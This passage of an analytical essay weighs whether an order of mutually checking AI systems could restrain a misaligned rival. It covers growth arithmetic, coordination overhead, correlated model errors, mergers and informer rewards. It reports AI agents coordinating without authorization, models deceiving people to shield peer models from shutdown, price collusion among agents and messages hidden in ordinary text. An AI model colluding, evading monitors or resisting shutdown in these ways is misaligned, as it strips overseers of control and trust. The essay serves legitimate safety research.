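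Another problem is that a system that doesn't care whether the world survives can use a productive but dangerous technology, while an order with a unanimity rule would give it up whenever its most cautious member objected. That might well be the right decision, but the order would still lose some growth. Christiano is not very worried about this problem, because he thinks someone trying to cause extinction is more likely to do so than someone who merely takes risks.

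A minority could also threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of everything, a threat the majority cannot make because it wants the world to survive. If the order needed unanimous consent to resist, one frightened member could force it to give in.

Finally, people want things other than influence over the distant future. If the rival invests all of its 1 unit and people invest only a tenth of their 99, the rival could end up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. Vetoes make this worse when veto holders would rather consume than invest, as Polish landowners did when they refused to pay for an army. But Holland's towns gave up control of their own excises when a Spanish army was nearby, so veto holders who can see the danger may be willing to pay.

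In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can compete even if people solve alignment and AI does all the work. He says an agreement can help both sides in an arms race, because both would rather spend less, but that agreements don't help against a rival that wants the race itself. His example is a "locust", a system that values growing and using up resources for their own sake.

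A system that wanted to make paperclips would not want to waste a galaxy's resources, because it could make paperclips out of them, so it might agree to a slower race through space. A system that cared only about spreading would burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else could not do the same without destroying what they wanted. Refusing to lie or exploit people may be a similar but smaller competitive disadvantage.

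Carlsmith's answer is to stop such systems from arising, or from growing large enough to matter. He finds this frightening because it takes a great deal of central control, which the people in charge might misuse. This choice would be especially hard for an order of mutual checks, which exists to prevent anyone from having that much power. But Carlsmith admits he picked the rival that suits his argument. A real misaligned system might want to preserve resources or have scruples, and nobody knows how likely a locust-like system is.

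### Ninety-nine units against one

A simple example shows how much a difference in growth rates matters. The order starts with 99 units of resources and doubles them every 8 months. The rival starts with 1 unit and doubles it every 6 months. These rates are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. If *S* is the order's size divided by the rival's at the start, and *o* and *r* are their doubling times in months, they become equal after:

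log₂(S) ÷ (1/r − 1/o) months

Here log₂(99) is about 6.63, and 1/6 − 1/8 is 1/24, so the rival reaches parity after 159 months, or about 13 years. If reviews and vetoes slow the order to one doubling every 12 months, the rival reaches parity in less than 7 years. The table gives the years to parity for other starting shares, with the rival still doubling every 6 months.

| Rival's share at the start | Order doubles every 7 months | Every 8 months | Every 12 months |
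|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 34.9 | 19.9 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 23.2 | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 11.1 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Lengthening the order's doubling time from 8 months to 12 brings parity forward by about as much as letting the rival start with 10% instead of 1%. If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, both sides double every 6 months and the rival never reaches parity.

Growth at these rates probably could not last 13 years. By then the rival would be about 96 million times its original size, and it would probably run short of land, energy or materials long before reaching that size. If growth stopped after five years, the rival would hold about 5% of all resources, or 24% if the order had been doubling every 12 months. A slower order may therefore keep its majority because growth stops before the rival can overtake it.

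The example also assumes that all the order's members grow at the same speed. Suppose instead that one of the 99 groups doubles every 6 months, like the rival, while the other 98 take 8 months. That group stays level with the rival, so the rival never holds more than half of the total. But after 13 years the rival, the fast group and the other 98 groups together would each hold about a third. The order would still be ahead, but it would depend heavily on one member, as the Holy Roman Empire depended on Austria.

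### Time to intervene

The order can act before the rival reaches parity. Suppose it can shut the rival down as long as the rival holds less than 10% of all resources. If the rival starts at 1%, it takes almost seven years to reach that limit when the order doubles every 8 months, and about three and a half years when the order doubles every 12 months. Even a very slow order could reach a decision in that time.

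If the rival hides its growth until it holds 5%, the order has only 26 months in the faster case and 13 in the slower one. The American states took more than three years to ratify the Articles of Confederation unanimously, so an order that slow would miss both deadlines.

Partial measures also help. If the order's resources double every 8 months, destroying half of the rival's resources delays parity by two years. Doing this every two years would keep the rival's share from growing, even if the order never defeated it. All of this assumes that the rival only grows and does not strike first.

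*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, uses a more detailed model to study when an economic lead lasts. The model tracks the gaps between two competing economies in AI technology, adoption, and hardware. Better technology leads to wider use, which generates experience that improves the technology, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Other forces, such as copying, close the gaps.

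Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly drawn values. In about a fifth of them, the follower tended to catch up. In between 39% and 62%, the leader's income grew to at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, depending on how long the first lead lasted and how quickly capital adjusted.

He then let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The toughest response combined tight limits on advanced chips with measures to slow the leader's construction of new hardware. It prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases where the leader's technology did not improve itself, but in only 12% of those where it did. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%.

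How often the leader pulls away depends largely on the ranges Sytsma chose for the model's inputs. One input governs whether a technology lead reinforces itself. Sytsma drew it evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so more than 60% of the draws were positive by assumption. The shares are therefore poor estimates of what will happen. The comparison between early and late action is more useful, and it agrees with the history of Qin, which became much harder to stop as it grew. Sytsma leaves out alignment failures, and his follower is a rival economy, whereas a multi-AI order would start out much larger than the system it had to stop.

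### When the larger side grows faster

With fixed doubling times, being larger does not make the order grow faster. That could change if AI systems and robots can do all the work, because more output would then pay for more workers, who would produce more output. Growth could keep speeding up, and Forethought points out that the larger economy would then pull away from the smaller one. It uses this equation, where *Y*₀ is an economy's size at the start and *k* is a constant:

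Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

If the order starts at 99 and the rival at 1, the order's size in the equation becomes infinite when *t* reaches 1/(99*k*), by which time the rival has grown by only about 1%. No real economy becomes infinite, but the result shows that a head start in size could be decisive.

The order gets this advantage only if its members trade and share technology as one economy. If the 99 groups cut themselves off from each other, each would be as small as the rival and grow no faster. If the order split up, as in Christiano's argument, it could therefore lose its best advantage. Forethought calculates that a trading bloc with more than half of world output could outgrow everyone else, even if its output fell for a while as it replaced goods it used to import.

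The rival could still keep up by copying the order's inventions. Forethought considers this the most convincing objection to its argument, because companies would compete to sell new technology abroad and a government would need a large, well-coordinated effort to stop them. Members of a multi-AI order would have a similar reason to sell to the rival. Letting a single veto block such sales would help the order here, because the technology would stay inside by default.

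Copying could also help the order if the rival were ahead. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader replied that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so if the leader progressed 100 times faster than normal, its ideas would not leak out 100 times faster. This objection is strong for human spies, but weaker for an order with AI systems that could study the rival's products themselves.

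Forethought also considers a single company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI, its closest case to a unified system. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If doubling took a year, roughly what the author expected soon after AI could match human workers, the company would need almost nine years to catch up, even if the rest of the world's capital did not grow. He later thought faster doubling was more plausible, because AI might have improved much further by then.

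Forethought reports that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A rival that started with 1% of world output and increased its share by the same factor would end up with 8%.

### What coordination costs

Nobody has measured how fast a checked order of powerful AI systems would grow, but researchers have compared single AI agents with teams. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, keeping the tools and instructions the same and the computing budgets similar.

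Teams with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. In a planning game, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent in the game could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. The team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the agent doing the crafting could have checked both itself. Averaged across all the tasks, teams did about as well as a single agent (0.3% worse).

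Communication used many extra tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes). Teams with a coordinator needed 285% more than a single agent, and teams whose members also talked to each other needed 515% more.

An overhead of 285% would effectively reduce the order's 99 units to about 26. If the order still grew as fast as the rival, it would stay about 26 times larger. If it doubled every 8 months and the rival every 6, the rival would catch up in about 9 years, instead of 13 without the overhead. A fixed coordination overhead is therefore much less dangerous to a large order than one that slows its growth.

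Checking also limited the spread of errors. By one measure based on records of the agents' work, errors spread 17 times as much, compared with a single agent, in teams that merged their results without checking them, but only 4 times as much in teams with a coordinator. The effect on final results was much smaller, with teams failing only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

These teams resemble a unified system more than a checked order, because all the agents on a team used the same model and worked towards the same goal. A unified system made of many copies would have similar overhead. A checked order would differ in the extra work and delay caused by distrust, such as verifying a rival's statements or waiting for its consent, which Kim and colleagues did not test. They also found that teams tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more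 than about 45% of the time. The strongest models they tested date from 2025, so better models may gain less from working in teams.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. The researchers treat eight as the efficient size, but total token use rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent used the fewest tokens. This part of the study measured token use, not software quality.

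Large teams use many tokens partly because 32 agents can form 496 pairs, any of which may need to talk. If 31 of them report only to one coordinator, there are just 31 links. Wu and colleagues built a team with a coordinator and limited communication. It did about as well as existing systems with a similar number of tokens, but it took longer. In a race against a unified system, the extra time could matter more than the tokens.

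### Leads and pauses among AI companies

Competition between AI companies gives some idea of how much delay an order's members can tolerate. Ajeya Cotra observes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other in capabilities for the last couple of years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. The leading company's system might then be so far ahead that no other AI could defend people against it. Cotra is describing a company that gains too much power, which could happen even if its AI were perfectly aligned.

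She considers keeping several companies level with each other, but thinks a close race leaves them less time to make their systems safe. One of her own suggestions is to require companies to sell any model they use internally. This would make it harder for one member of an order to pull ahead in secret, but it would also let a misaligned rival buy the best models.

A pause to fix a safety problem sets back a single company that pauses alone much more than it sets back an order that pauses together. In the example with 99 units against 1, if the whole order stopped growing for one month and then went back to doubling every 8 months, the rival would catch up three months earlier, after 13 years. A company with a three-month lead that paused alone for three months would lose the whole lead. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others to pause first, even when all of them could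 pause together and lose little.

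## Would a unified system absorb a checked order from within?

A misaligned system could take over a multi-AI order without growing faster than its members. If it controlled one important member, or enough votes to stop the others from acting, the order could keep its rules and 99% of the world's resources and still fail to restrain it.

### Capture, outgrowth and separate deals

An outsider can capture one veto holder, as foreign courts did when they paid Polish deputies. If the members are AI systems, the outsider could also break into a member's computers or tamper with its training. If all members must agree before the order shuts down a dangerous system, that system can keep running by controlling just one of them. Under Aarne and Petrie's expiring chip rules, a system that controlled one approver could threaten everyone's chips. Bribing a deputy captured only one vote, but a company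 may run thousands of copies of one model, and anyone who corrupts an update could capture them all at once.

One member can also outgrow the rest, as Prussia did inside the Holy Roman Empire. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether power will end up with one AI system or several, proposes as a first approximation that the first power-seeking general AI will probably dominate if it gains power quickly compared with the time until a second one appears. To illustrate, suppose the second system appears three months after the first, with as much power as the first had at the start. If the first doubles its power every six months, it will be only 1.4 times as strong as the second at that point. If it doubles every month, it will be 8 times as strong, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times.

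Finally, members can make separate bargains with the strongest power, as the other Warring States did with Qin. If an order of ten needs seven votes to restrain a member, four votes can block it, so the strongest member has to win over only three others. It might offer them computing power, or promise to leave their systems alone. A company short of chips could accept without thinking it had joined a conspiracy.

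### Checkers that think alike

The fourth route has no close counterpart in the history. Rome's two consuls shared interests, but each could still want more power for himself. A developer can run as many copies of an AI system as its chips allow. Two copies that pursue the same goal have no reason to care which of them holds power, so neither gains by restraining the other. Systems from different companies are not copies, but their similar training may lead them all to overlook the same danger, in which case ten checkers could protect the order no better than one or two.

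*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Models agreed more if they had the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models made more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, and harder questions explained little of it. If the trend continues, AI checkers will become less independent as they improve and people rely on them more.

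*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three developers, on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 a perfect match. Among human forecasters the figure is usually 0.1 to 0.3. If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors that correlate at *r*, the average of their forecasts is as good as the average of this many independent ones:

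n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Forecasters consulted | Independent equivalent if r = 0.2, as among people | Independent equivalent if r = 0.77, as among the models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

By this measure, a hundred such models would be little better than one. The result is a reason to doubt that three companies' systems amount to three separate checks, although GPT-4o is an old model, and models that make the same forecasting errors may not miss the same sabotage.

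How the order combines its systems' judgements also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong, the vote discarded a correct answer. An order that sent a question to a human whenever one system objected would preserve those answers, but with 15 systems it would also produce a great many false alarms.

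Similar systems can share mistakes without intending to cooperate, but they may also find it easier to cooperate on purpose. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated without authorization, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report the evaluation organization METR published that August. Many of the agents had the same objective. The incident is good evidence that copies and closely related systems can coordinate even when their developer tries to keep them apart. It provides little evidence about rival companies' systems with opposing goals, because none took part.

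### Why overseers might combine

Holden Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment* includes "AI checks and balances", the hope that people might use some AI systems to criticize, supervise and even rewrite others, and so get a safe result from systems that would not be safe on their own.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that having AI systems check each other will fail once the systems are smart enough to matter. They argue this in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a few children governing a city of sociopaths, who at first are busy fighting each other. The children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot, which works only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

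AI overseers are also hard to choose, because an overseer has to be clever enough to understand the tricks of the system it watches, but not so clever that people have to worry about it too. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is greatest when people use misaligned AIs to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. If that work succeeds, the misaligned systems permanently lose their chance at power, so their reason to combine is strongest just before it is finished.

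*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of the supplement, also argues that a balance of power among AIs might not protect people even if it lasted. Two AIs could respect each other's property while taking ours, just as a man can take his hens' eggs without getting a reputation as a thief. The supplement does not insist that a single AI will come to dominate, which it describes as hard to predict.

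If AIs can combine so easily, that undermines Madison's scheme, which relies on individuals being limited. An ambitious official can do little alone. He has to recruit helpers, which takes time, and any of them may warn his rivals. A system that can copy itself gets helpers that already share its goals. A University of Oxford lecture abstract, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), argues that people benefit from governing themselves by rules because they have limited memories, tend towards bias and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers, and that agents without these limits have less reason to value the rule of law. Still, copies need chips and electricity, so others could limit a member's copying if they controlled the supply.

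*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that AIs could join forces even if they hated each other. Its example is a tribal leader who tries to play two colonizing nations off against each other. The nations are old enemies, but they understand each other far better than he understands either of them and talk to each other much more often, so they see through his scheme and make a deal that leaves him worse off. One reader objected that real colonizers fought each other constantly, and that peoples such as the Cherokee fared much better than others, partly because of which colonizers they allied with. The objection is fair, but even this reader did not claim that the colonized generally ended up better off.

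### Trading or merging

In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) compared AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and put up with each other's secrets. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but it is harder to get everyone in the larger company to work in its owners' interests. Dai suggested that merging could be much more attractive to AIs, because they could create a third AI to pursue their combined goals.

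For example, let U_A and U_B be the scores that systems A and B give to an outcome. The new system would choose the outcome with the highest value of:

wU_A + (1 − w)U_B

The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, would depend on the strength of A's bargaining position. Suppose A and B are equally strong and a war between them would destroy a fifth of what they were fighting over. Each would have an even chance of winning the remaining 80%, which is worth 40% on average. If they merged and the new system served both equally, each could expect about 50%. Both would do better by merging than by fighting, but an order that relied on their rivalry would lose its check if they merged.

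The economist Robin Hanson suggested that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. In a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws for this, so preserving our laws would probably not help.

Dai also concluded that a corrigible AI, which lets people shut it down or change how it works, seemingly could not merge with one that refused this. He saw this as a competitive handicap because the corrigible AI would miss out on the advantages of merging. The same limit would also protect a multi-AI order, because a rival could not absorb a corrigible member by agreement while people kept control of it.

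### Paying informers

One reply is to reward the first system that reports a plot. In a simple example, people hold 60 units of resources and two AI systems hold 20 each. If the systems conspire and win, they get 50 each, and if they fail they lose everything. If the plot's chance of success is *q*, conspiring is worth an average of 50*q* to each system, which is more than the 20 it already holds whenever *q* is above 40%. If an informer also receives the other system's 20 units, informing is worth 40, and conspiring is better only when *q* is above 80%. If people added 11 units of their own, informing would be worth 51, more than the 50 from a plot that was sure to succeed.

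But the reward works only if a single report is enough to stop the plot. Once the systems could win even after a warning, they could take the 60 units without anyone's permission, which is the point of the treasure chest story. The informer must also believe that people will deliver the reward, and people who promised a misaligned AI a share of the future might have as much trouble being believed as English kings did before 1688.

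A system might also protect another one for reasons that the calculation leaves out. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that, without being asked, models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro deceived people to keep other models from being shut down, according to OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) and Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). The designers of an order should not assume that its members will inform on each other by default, though this finding does not prove that a large enough reward would fail.

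### Which differences prevent collusion

The engineer Eric Drexler gives the fullest reply in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He argues that people can get trustworthy answers from systems they do not trust by arranging those systems so that collusion fails. Some systems would propose plans, others would look for flaws, and humans would choose among the plans.

Unanimity was hard to reach in the Sejm, and the same arithmetic protects people from a plot that needs many AI systems to agree. If a plot needs all twenty systems and each independently has a 90% chance of joining, they all join only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). If the twenty are copies that always decide alike, they all join 90% of the time. The protection comes from differences between the systems, and it disappears if a few of them can carry out the plot without the rest.

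Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The last column of the table applies them to an order of AI systems from competing companies.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | An order of competing companies' systems |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Few companies at the frontier |
| Plots that need only some of the actors | Plots that need all of them | Depends on the decision rule |
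| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposing goals | Different owners, similar training |
| Free communication | Restricted communication | Members have to negotiate |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others can hardly see | Members deal with each other for years |
| Shared knowledge of all this | Little shared knowledge | Members know the rules and each other |

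Drexler's conditions suit his proposal, in which fixed models answer separate questions and see only the information they need. They suit a political order much less well, because its members have to remember past agreements and talk to each other. Restricting communication is also difficult if systems can hide messages in ordinary text, which Yudkowsky and Soares say even separately trained AIs can already do.

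Pricing experiments suggest which kinds of diversity reduce collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models set prices for competing sellers. Two agents that both planned far ahead charged 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one agent planned only for the short term, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices. Pairing a language model with an older kind of learning algorithm reduced it to between 2% and 8%. But when one model was less than half the size of the other, the markup was still 21%, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

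Adding sellers lowered prices only after a point. Three agents charged 36% above the competitive price, four charged 11% above it, and five charged 3% above it. Keppo and colleagues studied markets rather than plots against people, but their results are evidence against the idea that a strong AI and a weaker one will check each other merely because they differ in ability. An order would do better to give its members different objectives and information, and perhaps to include some systems that are not language models.

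*Colosseum* (2026), an audit of collusion in teams of AI agents, is weak evidence that agents collude without being told to. When two agents could talk in private but had no instructions to collude, they gained an advantage with 58% of the models, which matches 11 out of 19. Any gain above zero counted, so about half the models would have passed by chance if private talk made no difference. When the agents were told to collude, they gained an advantage with 79% of the models, which is harder to attribute to chance.

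### Checking what the systems report

Verification could make informers more useful. If one AI accuses another of stealing data, people may be able to check the accusation against computer records without trusting either system. They can also check a mathematical proof without trusting the system that wrote it. But two AIs might agree about everything that people can test this year and disagree about what a plan will do in ten years. People would then have to choose between them based on reputation, and a patient misaligned system could earn a good reputation.

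Some proposals would go further and check a system's goals. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* replies that people who could do this reliably would not need rival AIs, since they could just build one they knew to be safe. But a less reliable check could still be useful, because one that catches half of all misaligned systems could deter a plot among twenty, even though it would be far too weak for trusting a single AI. The order would need the check to fail at different times for different systems. If they all learned the same way to deceive it, testing twenty would be no better than testing one.

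### Whether misaligned systems can trust each other

Misaligned AI systems that conspired together would also have trouble trusting each other. Their goals might be very different, and the strongest could turn on the weaker ones once people could no longer restrain it. The king of Chu took a similar risk when he gave up an ally in exchange for a promise from Qin that he could not verify.

A merger would require even more, because both systems would have to identify their own goals, agree on how to weight them, and build a successor that reliably pursues the combination. If people have not learned how to give an AI the goals they intend, the first AIs capable of conspiring may not be able to either. Present systems cannot merge in Dai's sense. A system that could prove its honesty to another might also be able to fake the proof.

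Yudkowsky and Soares expect much more capable AIs to solve this problem. The AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or jointly supervise building a successor. They think people could not take part, because people could not tell a trustworthy design from a deceptive one. This assumes that AIs will learn to verify each other before people, with AI help, learn to verify AIs. If the ability develops gradually, there may be a period of unknown length when AI systems can oversee each other but cannot yet make binding deals.

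Distrust among AI systems would not be enough to protect people, because an alliance only has to last until it wins. Frederick the Great's Prussia had fought Austria over Silesia for years, but it still joined Austria and Russia in dividing Poland in 1772.
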